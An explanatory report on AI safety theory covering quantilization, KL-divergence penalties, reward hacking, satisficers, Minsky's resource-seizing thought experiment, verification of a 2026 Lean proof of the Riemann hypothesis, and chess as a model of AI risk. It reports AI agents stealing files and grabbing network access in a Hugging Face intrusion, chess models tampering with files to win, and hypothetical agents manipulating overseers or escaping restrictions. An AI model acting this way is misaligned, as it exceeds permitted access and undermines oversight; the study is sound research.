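Quantilization limits unusual actions without penalizing them. In 2015 Jessica Taylor proposed ranking actions by expected score and picking at random from the top fraction *q* of a base distribution, such as the actions people would ordinarily take. *New paper* (2015), a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, describes the result as a compromise between a human and a maximizer. With *q* = 1 the system imitates people, and as *q* approaches zero it becomes a maximizer restricted to actions people might take.

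*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates the key property that a quantilizer picks any action at most 1/*q* times as often as the base distribution does. If no action has a negative cost, the quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most 1/*q* times that of the base distribution.

Suppose *q* = 0.01 and an ordinary person is equally likely to choose any of 10,000 plans for making money, one of which would accidentally cause a million dollars of damage to strangers. The expected damage from that person's choice is $100. The quantilizer picks at random from the 100 most profitable plans, so its expected damage is $10,000, or 100 times as much, if the harmful plan is among them, and zero otherwise. If the harmful plan were the most profitable, a maximizer would choose it and cause the full million dollars of damage.

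A hundred times the ordinary harm can still be a lot. In the reservoir example, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 could raise the chance of pressing the button at each step from 0.01% to at most 1%. At 1%, the reservoir ends up empty about 64 times as often as usual, which is within the hundredfold cap but still a 63% chance of disaster.

A quantilizer can increase the risk of harm more when the harm takes several unusual actions in a row. If draining the reservoir requires two successive actions, each with an ordinary probability of 0.01%, ordinary behaviour drains it once in 100 million attempts. A quantilizer that chooses each action separately could drain it once in 10,000 attempts, which is 10,000 times as often. This helps explain why, as MIRI notes, ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

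The guarantee also depends on which hidden effects are possible. Carey divides performance into an explicit score and a hidden part that the designer forgot to write down. Taylor's guarantee holds when the hidden part can make an action much worse than its score suggests but not much better. Suppose ordinary behaviour includes one action with a hidden benefit of a million dollars and an equally common one with a hidden cost of a million. The two cancel out on average, so ordinary behaviour looks harmless, but a quantilizer might keep the costly action and drop the beneficial one. If hidden effects have no limit in either direction, only imitation keeps a guarantee. The essay *when to use quantilization* argues that hidden effects should be modelled this way for a fully general, autonomous task, where actions can have complex and far-reaching effects.

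Carey's experiments gave mixed results. The three tasks were driving a car out of a valley, making a one-legged robot hop, and playing video pinball without running up the score by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Quantilizers beat pure optimizers on all three, because the optimizers earned high explicit scores by gaming them. But a quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping task, with *q* = 0.01. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the driving task and in pinball, even though pinball was the only task in which the guarantee applied. Carey notes that the quantilizers learned from a limited sample of human play and only approximated the ideal distribution, so the guarantee didn't strictly cover them.

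### When a tiny divergence hides a huge score

A KL penalty can also fail in a single step. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies a proxy *U* that is the sum of the true value *V* and an error *X*. Whether a limit on KL divergence protects *V* depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding *x* shrinks more slowly than any exponential. In symbols, e^(*tx*) × Pr(*X* > *x*) grows without limit as *x* increases, for every *t* > 0. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy, there are policies with arbitrarily high average proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy.

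The trick is to make enormous scores slightly less rare. Imagine that under the base policy the chance of a score above *x* is 1/*x*³, which is heavy-tailed. A new policy scores above 1,000 on 1% of occasions and otherwise behaves as before, which raises the average by about 10 or more. Another scores above a million on 0.001% of occasions, for about the same gain. Compare their KL divergences with those of policies that do the same when the chance of a score above *x* is e^(−*x*), which is light-tailed:

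| | Above 1,000, 1% of the time | Above 1,000,000, 0.001% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy tail, 1/*x*³ | 0.15 nats | 0.0003 nats |
| Light tail, e^(−*x*) | 9.9 nats | 10.0 nats |

With the heavy tail, aiming for rarer and larger scores achieves the gain with almost no KL divergence. With the light tail, the gain requires about 10 nats whether or not the policy aims for rarer scores, because scores that high were much rarer to begin with. Kwa and colleagues prove that with light tails a small KL divergence allows only a small gain in the proxy. If the error is also independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, relaxing the KL penalty can raise the true value by any amount.

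They add that the weakness also affects KL limits on occupancy, so measuring states instead of actions doesn't fix it. Chi-squared does better in this example. For the heavy tail, it rises from about 100,000 to 100 million as the scores get rarer, so a limit on it would block both policies. A chi-squared limit works as long as the base policy's scores have a finite variance, which Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem also requires. With an even heavier tail, such as 1/*x*^1.5, it fails too.

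The theorem describes a milder result than "catastrophic" suggests. The policy earns a huge proxy reward while the true value stays about the same as under the base policy, so optimization brings no real benefit but does no harm either. Kwa and colleagues expect actual losses in some realistic cases, where increasing the error uses resources that could have gone into quality.

It is also unclear how often the condition holds. The researchers examined two open reward models and found scores that looked light-tailed, though one test on random text was ambiguous. They then searched for text that one of the models would rate very highly. A chatbot that used the best string they found 1% of the time would have gained less than 0.03 in reward, despite a KL divergence of about 13 nats. But rewards in other settings, such as profits, may well be heavy-tailed. Capping the reward, for example at 1,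 prevents this failure because it rules out extremely high values.

### When the limit blocks improvements too

All these methods assume that good behaviour is closer to ordinary behaviour than bad behaviour is. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (June 2026) tested that assumption for limits on occupancy. In each of four small grid worlds, they trained a safe policy, a hacking policy and an "Oracle" that learned from the true reward. They scored each policy by its proxy reward minus λ times its distance from the safe policy, then checked whether any penalty weight λ would rank the Oracle above the other two.

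A penalty on distance from the safe policy can favor the Oracle only if the hacker is far enough away relative to the reward it earns. Suppose the safe policy earns a proxy reward of 10, the Oracle 14 and the hacker 30. If the Oracle is at distance 2 from the safe policy, its extra reward of 4 outweighs the penalty only if the penalty weight λ is below 2. If the hacker is at distance 3, it beats the Oracle unless λ is above 16, so no λ makes the Oracle score highest. If the hacker is at distance 20, the Oracle scores highest for any λ between about 0.9 and 2.

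In the grid worlds, there was often no suitable weight. The researchers tried two divergences and two ways of turning each trained network into a policy, with ten training runs for each world. Some weight ranked the Oracle first in 42 of the 160 combinations, or about 26%.

| | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax policy, √χ² | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
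| Softmax policy, KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Mostly greedy policy, √χ² | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| Mostly greedy policy, KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

No penalty weight worked in Rocks and Diamonds. Diamonds are worth +1 per step and rocks −1, but a switch changes the observed reward for rocks to +10. Exploiting the switch earns so much observed reward that a penalty strong enough to prevent it also makes collecting diamonds score lower than staying with the safe policy.

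The test is narrow because it compares only three finished policies. Training a system with the penalty might have produced a fourth policy that was both safe and better than the safe one tested. Opryshko and colleagues also present the result as a reason to prefer their own method, which accepts a new experience into training only if the system's current reward estimates predict that learning from it won't make things worse. The method needs a starting set of experiences free of hacking. They concede that it might not have stopped the boat in Coast Runners, because a system that had already learned to value the targets would accept experiences of circling them.

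Their results for Tomato Watering seem to conflict with those of Laidlaw and colleagues, whose occupancy limit worked very well in another version of the tomato world. The difference probably comes from the base policies. Laidlaw and colleagues trained theirs on the true reward and then had it act at random 10% of the time. To improve on it, a system mostly had to stop making random moves, so it stayed close to the base policy. The safe policy in the 2026 study had learned in a world without the hack and transferred imperfectly to the full one, so behaving well there could require departing much further from that policy.

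## The cauldron and the Riemann hypothesis: tasks with a top score outside games

No result in chess or Go scores higher than a win, so a program that has won has nothing more to gain. But a top score doesn't make every strong optimizer safe. Outside a game, an optimizer can rarely be certain that it has succeeded, and it can usually do something to become more certain.

### Filling a cauldron

In the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy enchants a broom to fetch water and the broom floods the house. Yudkowsky retells it with an artificial agent that has to fill a cauldron, which takes four buckets. If the agent's score rises with the amount of water, 4,000 buckets score higher than four, which explains the flood. Suppose instead that the score is 1 if the cauldron holds at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise. The agent pours in four buckets and calculates that its chance of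 success is 99.9% rather than 100%, because someone might remove the water or a part might fail. Building a second agent to keep refilling the cauldron would raise the chance to 99.99%, and the expected score from 0.999 to 0.9999, so it builds one.

Suppose each additional helper also cuts the remaining chance of failure by a factor of ten. The last column of the table subtracts 0.00001 from the score for each helper.

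| Helpers | Chance of failure | Expected score, helpers free | Expected score, helpers cost 0.00001 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 0.99989 |
| 2 | 0.00001 | 0.99999 | **0.99997** |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 0.999999 | 0.999969 |
| 4 | 0.0000001 | 0.9999999 | 0.9999599 |

If there is no penalty for building helpers, there is no best number of them, because each one raises the expected score. The agent keeps building until it runs out of materials. (In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, the expected score rounds to exactly 1 at the fourteenth helper, so more helpers would add nothing, but it would be unwise to rely on this.) With a penalty for each helper, the agent stops at two. The first helper adds 0.0009 and the second adds 0.00009, but the third adds only 0.000009, which is less than the penalty.

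The figure for the effort involved doesn't have to be accurate. If it were a million times smaller, the agent would build eight helpers instead of two, which is still a small crew. So the flood depends heavily on the assumption that extra effort uses no resources, which is never true of real machines.

Whether the crew stays small also depends on how effective the helpers are. With a penalty of 0.000001 per helper, the agent would build three if each cut the remaining risk tenfold, but 230 if each cut it by only 1%. If the main danger is a crack in the cauldron, more helpers with buckets may achieve very little, which gives the agent a reason to look for a different kind of plan.

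### A cost on the wrong thing

A penalty protects people only if it rises with the harm they suffer. Suppose the agent could divert a river through the room, which would be certain to keep the cauldron full, and the penalty term counts the diversion as one helper. The agent would divert the river, because doing so would give an expected score of 1 − 0.00001 = 0.99999, compared with 0.99997 for two helpers with buckets. The penalty per helper is large enough to prevent a crowd of helpers, but it doesn't include the harm from the flood.

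Yudkowsky's example of a failed patch is a rule that the agent may not move more than 50 kilograms of material. The agent moves less than 50 kilograms to build other agents, which build more agents, and the workplace still floods. When one extreme plan is excluded, the highest-scoring plan left is likely to be extreme too. He lists several possible solutions, including an agent whose objective covers everything people value and an agent that avoids large impacts of any kind. But he notes that nobody had found a formula that captured the right meaning of impact, and that avoiding large impacts would not prevent every case of the problem.

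A top score does limit how much risk the agent will take. Suppose it could seize the city's waterworks, with a 99% chance of keeping the cauldron full and a 1% chance that people would stop it and empty the cauldron. Its expected score would be 0.99, lower than the 0.999 it expects from pouring four buckets and stopping. An agent that scored one point per bucket would accept the same gamble if the waterworks could supply 4,000 buckets, because its expected score would be 0.99 × 4,000 = 3,960, compared with 4 for pouring four buckets.

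This caution disappears when the ordinary method is likely to fail. An agent whose honest plan works 1% of the time raises its expected score by taking any gamble that works 2% of the time, regardless of its other effects. Palisade's chess models were in that position against Stockfish, and so is anyone who tries to solve a famous open problem in mathematics.

### Settling for good enough

Designers might instead tell the agent to accept any plan with an expected score of at least 0.999, which would make it a satisficer. Four buckets are enough to reach that score, so the agent doesn't need to build a helper.

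But flooding the room is good enough too. The threshold rules out bad plans but doesn't favour mild plans over extreme ones, so something else in the agent has to choose between them. Yudkowsky imagines that the part of the agent that proposes plans also minimizes the disk space it uses. "Leave the tap running" might take less space to store than "add four buckets, check the level and stop". A satisficer might also build a maximizer to do the task, since that would meet the threshold as well.

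These examples show that a satisficer can choose an extreme plan, but not that it tends to. Saving disk space could just as easily favour the four buckets, and a search that starts with what people normally do would find the buckets first. A quantilizer builds in that starting point by choosing among ordinary actions, whereas a satisficer's threshold contains no information about which actions are ordinary.

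The threshold can cause trouble. If a cautious designer raises it to 0.9999 to get a little more reliability, the four-bucket plan no longer qualifies, even though it is the only plan anyone wanted. The plan with a helper and the flood both still qualify.

### Minsky's machine

In a well-known thought experiment, a machine whose only goal is to prove the Riemann hypothesis decides it needs more computing power and takes over the Earth's resources to build it. A proof is either found or not, so this task has a top score, as the cauldron task does, but the machine's plan is still extreme.

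People usually attribute the idea to Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory. In their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (2003), Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig wrote that Minsky "once suggested" it. The wiki entry *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* attributes it only "possibly" to Minsky. In the entry's version, the machine turns all the matter in the solar system into computers and exterminates humanity in the process.

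A better-documented version is about chess. Muehlhauser's *Minsky on AI risk in the 80s and 90s* quotes Eric Drexler, a nanotechnology researcher whose doctoral committee Minsky chaired. Drexler recalled Minsky remarking in about 1990 that a machine trying to play perfect chess might convert the resources of the universe into computers as a subgoal. Minsky compared this with an infant learning language as a subgoal of getting a drink of water. The account depends on Drexler's memory alone, and he published it in 2015, about 25 years after the conversation.

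Minsky had already published a related warning in a 1983 afterword to Vernor Vinge's novel *True Names*, which Muehlhauser also quotes. He warned against programs designed to make themselves ever more powerful, because he thought a slight accident of careless design could lead such machines to put their goals ahead of ours. The remark about chess extends this worry to a machine that was asked only for good moves.

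The thought experiment works only if more computing power makes a proof more likely, the machine can get that power, and the objective doesn't penalize taking it. The machine must also choose among all available actions, including buying, stealing and building, not just among possible proofs.

### The proof of November 2026

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann hypothesized that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on the line with real part 1/2. If true, this would give the best possible bound on how far the number of primes up to a given size can be from its expected value.

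On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's model Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) explains that Alpöge is a number theorist and a junior fellow at Harvard who now works at Anthropic. He posted a four-page note but no paper. The proof was about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step.

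The argument derives from one that Sergei Stepanov devised for a simpler relative of the hypothesis, which concerns curves over finite number systems. To find an upper limit on the number of solutions to an equation, Stepanov constructed a polynomial with a repeated zero at each solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if it has a zero repeated ten times at each solution, there can be at most 100 solutions.

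Mathematicians call the number of repeats the multiplicity and normally detect it by taking derivatives, but ordinary whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. Using ideas from a simpler test case, Alpöge and Claude tried to imitate multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts, which are operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. For a weighted sum over the primes and prime powers up to *X*, Claude suggested a chain of about √*X* links, or about 1,000 when *X* = 1,000,000. Alpöge thought this suggestion would astonish other mathematicians.

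People and AI both contributed. Alpöge steered the work toward a setting in which two earlier ideas could be combined. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The timeline in Alpöge's note runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result about Stepanov's method, to 16 November.

An earlier attempt began in August 2026, when an Anthropic employee asked an unreleased version of Claude to make a serious attempt at the problem. According to Anthropic, it found no proof but raised the proven minimum share of zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%.

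Few people expected a full proof so soon. Mowshowitz reports that the forecast on Metaculus was still about 2035 just before the announcement. When asked for the chance of success within a 40-day window, Claude estimated 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. With an estimate that low, a machine that maximized the probability of a proof would have had a strong reason to seize more computing power, because almost all of that probability was still left to gain. There is no sign that Claude seized any, however much the search used.

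### How people checked it

"Lean accepts the code" is a proxy for "someone has proved the Riemann hypothesis", and a strong optimizer could satisfy the proxy without proving the hypothesis. It might change a definition to make the theorem trivial, add an unproved assumption, or exploit a bug in the checker. Eight days before the release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard posted four questions to ask about any AI-generated Lean proof. Does the formal statement match the informal one? Does the code compile? Does it prove the statement it is supposed to prove? Does it rely on a bug in Lean's kernel, the small core program that makes the final check?

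According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), all four answers were satisfactory. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Volunteers put it in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Dozens of people compiled the code. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proved incapable of accepting a false one.

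The checkers worked on an export of the proof that contained no executable code, so malicious code hidden in the source files could not affect them. The export limits a prover much as a referee program that accepted only legal moves would have limited Palisade's chess models.

In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) describes a separate check he ran on servers at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, and the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. An independently written kernel checked the 1,484,729 declarations behind the theorems and found no errors. The theorems also cover a broader version of the hypothesis, for a family of functions related to zeta.

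These volunteers were doing roughly what the agent with the cauldron did. They already had a proof that was very probably right, and they added one independent checker after another to reduce the remaining doubt. After about a day they declared full confidence, rather than adding checkers indefinitely. Each extra check used time and electricity and had less doubt left to remove.

### A proof that nobody could read

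Yates (2026) suggests in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that the proof might be mathematics' "Move 37 moment". The comparison fits well in one way, since both involved a surprising step that worked. But the proof departed from ordinary human practice much more in its form than in its ideas.

*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions of the claimed proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. Someone who read 100 pages a day would need almost seven years to finish. On the day of the release, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page proposed proof that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Within hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in it.

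The proof is strange, but its ideas come largely from earlier work. A number theorist whom Torres cites sees in the argument most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

Lean can accept a proof that no person can follow, so readability was not part of the test this proof had to pass. The proof ended up far harder to read than normal. This supports Russell's point about omitted variables better than AlphaGo's narrow wins do, because mathematicians care about understanding a proof. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, expects distilling the ideas to take years.

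There is less reason to think optimization pushed the length upward. Nothing rewarded a longer proof, and indifference to length would produce the same result. Alpöge suspected that he had built many poor choices into the argument, and he expected much shorter versions soon. The loss is also easy to repair. By 22 November Rubinstein had a 265-page draft guide, written with three AI systems, though it relies on the Lean code for thirteen hypotheses. His page also records a check of a shortened proof, dated 25 November.

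The proof that a machine checks can also differ from the one that people read. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on OpenAI's result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. The paper shows that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one that accompanied it, so the formal check did not guarantee the written argument. Alpöge's release avoided that problem because it had no written argument.

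### Unique games

OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture on 6 October, with a formal version in Lean. It was another case in which unusual methods produced the intended result.

In a unique game, the solver colours the points of a network. Each link has a rule under which the colour at one end allows exactly one colour at the other. If some colouring obeys every rule, it is easy to find, because the solver can try each colour at one point and follow the links. Subhash Khot conjectured in 2002 that when a few rules have to be broken and there are enough colours, it is NP-hard to find a colouring that obeys more than 1% of the rules, even if one exists that obeys 99%. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are easy to check.

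The conjecture matters because it implies that many other problems are hard too. Suppose a planner wants to split a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. A method from the 1990s guarantees about 87.8% of the best possible number. If the conjecture is true, guaranteeing any higher percentage is NP-hard.

In his October 2026 blog post *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. That makes it a clear case of atypical means. But mathematicians value new constructions, and a problem that has resisted experts for decades probably needs one. An unfamiliar method is therefore hardly a warning sign in mathematics, and even a very strange proof may establish nothing beyond the theorem its author set out to prove.

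### Searching for proofs and searching for plans

These results show that a system can solve the problem Minsky named without taking over anything, but they leave open what the kind of machine in his thought experiment would do.

A simple program can write out every possible string of symbols in order of length and submit each one to a proof checker. If the theorem has a proof, the program will eventually find it, and no other method can beat that guarantee. The program is also harmless because it only ever chooses the next string. Even if it ran for a billion years, it would never buy a computer. A planner that considers every action that might lead to a proof could be much worse at mathematics and still be much more dangerous.

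The simple program is also hopelessly slow. A useful system has to decide which ideas to pursue and how to use its computing time, which makes it a little closer to the planner. Claude was somewhere between the two. It worked for weeks with an expert who chose directions and judged its work, while Torres notes that most of the 377 results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt. Neither system chose among all the actions in the world to maximize the chance of a proof.

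Yudkowsky takes little comfort from the peaceful result. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, he compares the proof to a private company announcing that it has enriched a million tons of uranium to 15%, short of weapons grade. The product may not be deadly yet, but the process could soon yield something that is. He argues that the same methods should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including making better AI.

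That argument is about capability, and the proof supports it. The proof offers little evidence either way on whether more capable systems will pursue extreme plans, because the system that found it had a much narrower range of options than Minsky's machine. In his entry on edge instantiation, Yudkowsky warns that an agent may look normal while it has few options and turn to extreme solutions once it has more. Good behaviour during a search for proofs wouldn't rule out a later turn to extreme solutions.

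The intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026 is closer to what Minsky described, although it had nothing to do with mathematics. Some of the agents' assignments were impossible to complete honestly. Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote an investigation of the incident, said in a September interview that the agents had worked hard to get better internet infrastructure. They often reasoned that it might be generally useful to the group, but had no specific plan for using it to cheat.

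The agents sought resources to get a passing grade, but on a small scale: they gained some network access and stole a few files. Giving similar agents an open problem, a bank account and a month without supervision would be a much closer test of Minsky's idea than either of the proofs.

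## Chess as a model of the world: what a game must contain to test the claim

Testing Minsky's idea on a very strong system would be dangerous if he was right, so people who argue about extreme outcomes often reason from games instead. Chess, a common choice, appears in *The Problem*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)'s case for a worldwide halt to work on superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at everything.

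### From Stockfish to the physical universe

MIRI uses Stockfish to illustrate goal-oriented behaviour. Stockfish keeps playing to win whatever its opponent does, but it drops any plan that stops working and finds another. MIRI uses the term only to mean that a system persistently changes the world in ways that lead to a particular long-term result, whether or not it has anything like desires. MIRI expects superintelligence to behave this way because long tasks keep producing obstacles, and a system that gave up or got sidetracked would fail at them.

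Stockfish captures pieces because this helps it win, not because it hates them. In the same way, MIRI argues, a superintelligence would be trying to win at a goal its developers hadn't intended, "but with the game board replaced with the physical universe". MIRI also quotes Russell, who calls the world "a larger chess board" on which machines may one day make better moves than people, and assumes that people would then lose at some point.

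Someone who loses to Stockfish can get up and have lunch. Losing a contest in the world can mean anything from missing a contract to dying, and the analogy doesn't settle which. To get from "it wins by moves we cannot foresee" to "the world ends in a state we cannot survive", an argument needs at least these premises:

- Someone builds a system that outplays people in the world at large, not just in one game.
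- The system keeps pursuing some goal past whatever obstacles it meets.
- The goal leaves out things that people need to stay alive.
- Pursuing the goal uses up or disturbs those things. (A goal can ignore people and also leave them alone.)
- The system is able to bring about a state that people would not survive.
- Every restriction that people place on the system fails.

Chess gives some support to the premises about skill and persistence. MIRI defends the others on different grounds. It expects training to give an AI stand-ins for the goals its developers intended, much as evolution gave people a taste for sweet and fatty food instead of a concern for good nutrition. It thinks conflict would follow because air, sunlight and water are useful for almost any project, and because people might build a rival system. On ability, it argues that a mind 10,000 times as fast as a human one would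 do about 200 years of thinking every week, though it accepts that physical experiments would slow that mind down.

MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% without an aggressive policy response. If the six premises were independent, each would need a probability of about 98% to give that figure. Even if chess had proved the premises about skill and persistence, the other four would still need about 97% each. The premises are not independent, since a system that outperforms people in every domain is also more likely to get past their restrictions. But the calculation shows roughly how little of the argument chess could support.

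MIRI itself warns that watching someone use power in a board game won't reveal whether they would abuse real power. MIRI means this as a warning against false reassurance, but it is an equally good reason not to treat behavior in a game as evidence of danger.

### Does a chess engine have a goal?

*Chess bots do not have goals*, a forum post written partly in response to *The Problem*, denies that a chess engine tries to win in any sense that extends beyond the board. After training, the engine gets no reward for winning. It doesn't look for more games to win or set traps for weaker players, and if its opponent makes an illegal move, it doesn't claim victory or cheat in return.

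Suppose one program follows the rule "play the legal move most likely to win", and another follows the rule "do whatever is most likely to make me the recorded winner". If both can only make legal moves, they play the same chess, so their results in training can't favour either rule. They behave differently only if they can also do something else, such as crash the opponent's computer. The critic sees no reason for training to produce the second rule, because any part of the network that modelled the outside world would take capacity away from chess. A commenter adds that, by one estimate, AlphaGo had only about 8.2 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), which leaves little room for knowledge of anything but Go.

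An institute staff member who had worked on *The Problem* replied that nobody there, as far as they knew, thinks more optimization would make a chess engine dangerous. On this view, chess engines pursue goals but are safe because they have so few possible outputs that people can list them all and check whether any could do harm. A chess move goes from one of 64 squares to another, which gives at most 64 × 63 = 4,032 pairs, plus a choice of piece when a pawn promotes. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰⁰ different 100-word strings, which is too many to check in advance.

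The staff member also thought the critic had read too much into the example. The staff member used chess to reply to people who say that AI will never beat humans at cognitive tasks, or never pursue one end over a long series of steps, and called such replies "existence proofs" because they show that something is possible. The critic said that no reasonable person holds either view, and the staff member answered that members of the public express them very often.

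This use of chess is modest and defensible. It gives us a reason not to dismiss one of the steps toward catastrophe, but no reason to think catastrophe is likely.

Both sides agree that chess engines are safe, but their explanations lead to different predictions about other systems. The critic came to think that narrow training matters more than the number of outputs, and argued that a language model that practised chess would become good at it without acquiring a wish to win at anything else.

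Neither explanation is complete, because the danger depends on what each output can cause. Suppose someone connects a chess engine to a railway junction, so that every knight move throws a switch. The engine was trained only on chess and has fewer than 5,000 possible moves, yet it now derails trains while playing normal chess. Checking the list of moves would prevent this only if the checker knew about the railway. A theorem prover, by contrast, can produce millions of lines of text without harming anyone if only a proof checker reads them.

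The language models Palisade tested, which had broad training and control of a computer, did interfere with files outside the board. Both explanations allow for that, so we can't use the result to choose between them.

The two sides also use "goal" differently. The critic says that a system has a goal if a simple description of the goal predicts what the system does. "Trying to win" predicts an engine's moves very well, but it wrongly predicts that the engine would unplug a rival if it could. MIRI does define goal-oriented behaviour, so the critic is slightly unfair to complain that *The Problem* uses "goal" some 80 times without defining it. But MIRI's definition refers to changing the world, and Stockfish changes only the position on a board.

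### Keeping the optimization on the board

Optimization is safe as long as it stays inside a game. A chess engine can find brilliant moves without resisting shutdown, because none of its moves affects the off switch. More training doesn't obviously change this. If DeepMind had kept training AlphaZero, its program for chess, Go and shogi, it would probably have become better at Go without trying to acquire more computers. An unusual sequence of moves might exploit a software fault, but the program would probably find a sequence that caused a crash long before it found one that let it take over the machine.

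Some researchers think science could be confined in the same way as chess, with people selecting a system's outputs only for their scientific merit and never for their effects on the world. Others reply that a system capable of new science has to learn new skills and may seek more computing power, and that it is hard to keep all of this within the research task. Finding a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis is at least one very demanding task that could be confined this way. It is still unclear how loosely a task can be defined before the optimization spreads beyond it, and how much people could achieve by combining systems that are each confined to their own task.

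Two computer scientists doubt for another reason that the world is like a larger chessboard. For people to lose control, they argue, AI systems with long-term goals would have to beat people who have powerful AI tools of their own, and it isn't clear that long-term planning gives much of an advantage. In chess, a queen sacrifice can lead to a win many moves later because the rules never change and both players can see the whole board. The real world is chaotic. A better weather model, for example, improves forecasts for days or weeks, but beyond that it does no better than the seasonal average. They expect very elaborate plans to fail in the same way.

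One reply is that chaos erases the effects of early actions only in systems that stay within a limited range of states, and that resources and technology have no such limit on any scale that matters here. Suppose two firms start at the same size, and one grows by 3% a year and the other by 5%. After a century, the first is 19 times its starting size and the second is 131 times. Even if bad luck then halves the faster firm and good luck adds 50% to the slower one, the faster firm is still more than twice as large. Weather does stay within a limited range, and a two-degree difference in today's temperature is almost useless for predicting the weather a year from now.

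The sceptics answered that steady growth is the predictable part, which a simple rule captures about as well as an elaborate one, and that the rest is noise nobody can plan around. This is a good objection to the claim that clever planning wins, but a weaker one to the claim that the result could be extreme, because a simple rule such as "reinvest everything" can also end with one party owning nearly everything. A Go board has only 361 points to own, whereas the world's physical limits are much farther away.

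### What a model has to contain

*Extinction Risks from AI*, by Vojtech Kovarik, Chris van Merwijk and Ida Mattsson, sets out what a model would need before it could test an argument of this kind. The paper begins with an example in which Alice believes her rocket will land on the Moon. Bob says it will miss, because it is pointed at where the Moon is now and the Moon will move before the rocket gets there. A model can be inaccurate in many ways and still help settle this disagreement, but it must at least include the Moon's movement.

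The argument that the three researchers examine is that people can't specify their values perfectly, that a misspecified goal gives an AI reasons to take the environment apart for resources, that doing this to an extreme would kill everyone, and that restrictions would fail against a powerful enough agent. They derive these conditions for a model that could test it:

- **Accuracy:** Someone must have designed or chosen the model as a reasonable picture of the thing it represents.
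- **No labels:** The things people care about must arise from smaller parts of the environment. A model with one button marked "help" and another marked "harm" fails.
- **Dismantling:** The agent must be able to change or take apart virtually anything.
- **Extinction:** Some outcomes must represent the end of humanity.
- **Ways around restrictions:** The model must contain at least one of four things: other agents or powerful processes that react flexibly, the ability to make copies, restrictions that exist only inside the environment, or dynamics that the designer didn't know about.

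Their example for the last condition is a robot told to stay inside a chalk circle. It could persuade a person to act for it, upload a copy of itself to a nearby computer, rub out the chalk, or find an unforeseen way to manipulate its overseer into cancelling the order.

Kovarik and colleagues mention several games in passing but don't check any of them against every condition. Two of these games have not appeared earlier in this report. In Diplomacy, players negotiate alliances and fight over a map of Europe, and in Core War, programs compete for control of a virtual computer. The table shows the researchers' own verdicts in bold, and the other entries are inferences from their definitions.

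| | Accuracy | No labels | Dismantling | Extinction | Ways around restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | **Not as a metaphor for war** | No | No | No | Barely: an opponent reacts |
| Go | No | No | No | No | Barely: an opponent reacts |
| Coast Runners | No | No | No | **No** | **Yes, to a limited degree: unknown dynamics** |
| Diplomacy | No | Partly: players want to enjoy themselves | No | No | **Yes: other people react** |
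| Core War | No | No | Mostly: programs can overwrite memory | No | **Yes: copying, and restrictions inside the game** |

The researchers accept the usual mathematical model of chess for studying chess, but not for studying a war between two medieval kingdoms. It therefore seems unlikely to work as a model of AI in the world. The last condition is there because an agent might recruit others to act for it, and a chess player can't recruit the opponent. Chess and Go still arguably meet the condition's wording, because an opponent in either game reacts flexibly.

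In Coast Runners, the boat can crash, which might represent its captain's death, but Kovarik and colleagues say this isn't enough to represent extinction. They count the boat's endless circling as a limited example of dynamics the designers hadn't known about.

None of the five games has an outcome that represents human extinction, so none can test the whole argument, but some could test parts of it. Diplomacy is reasonable for studying whether an agent manipulates people to get around a restriction, and Core War for studying copying. The researchers think dividing the problem this way might give useful results.

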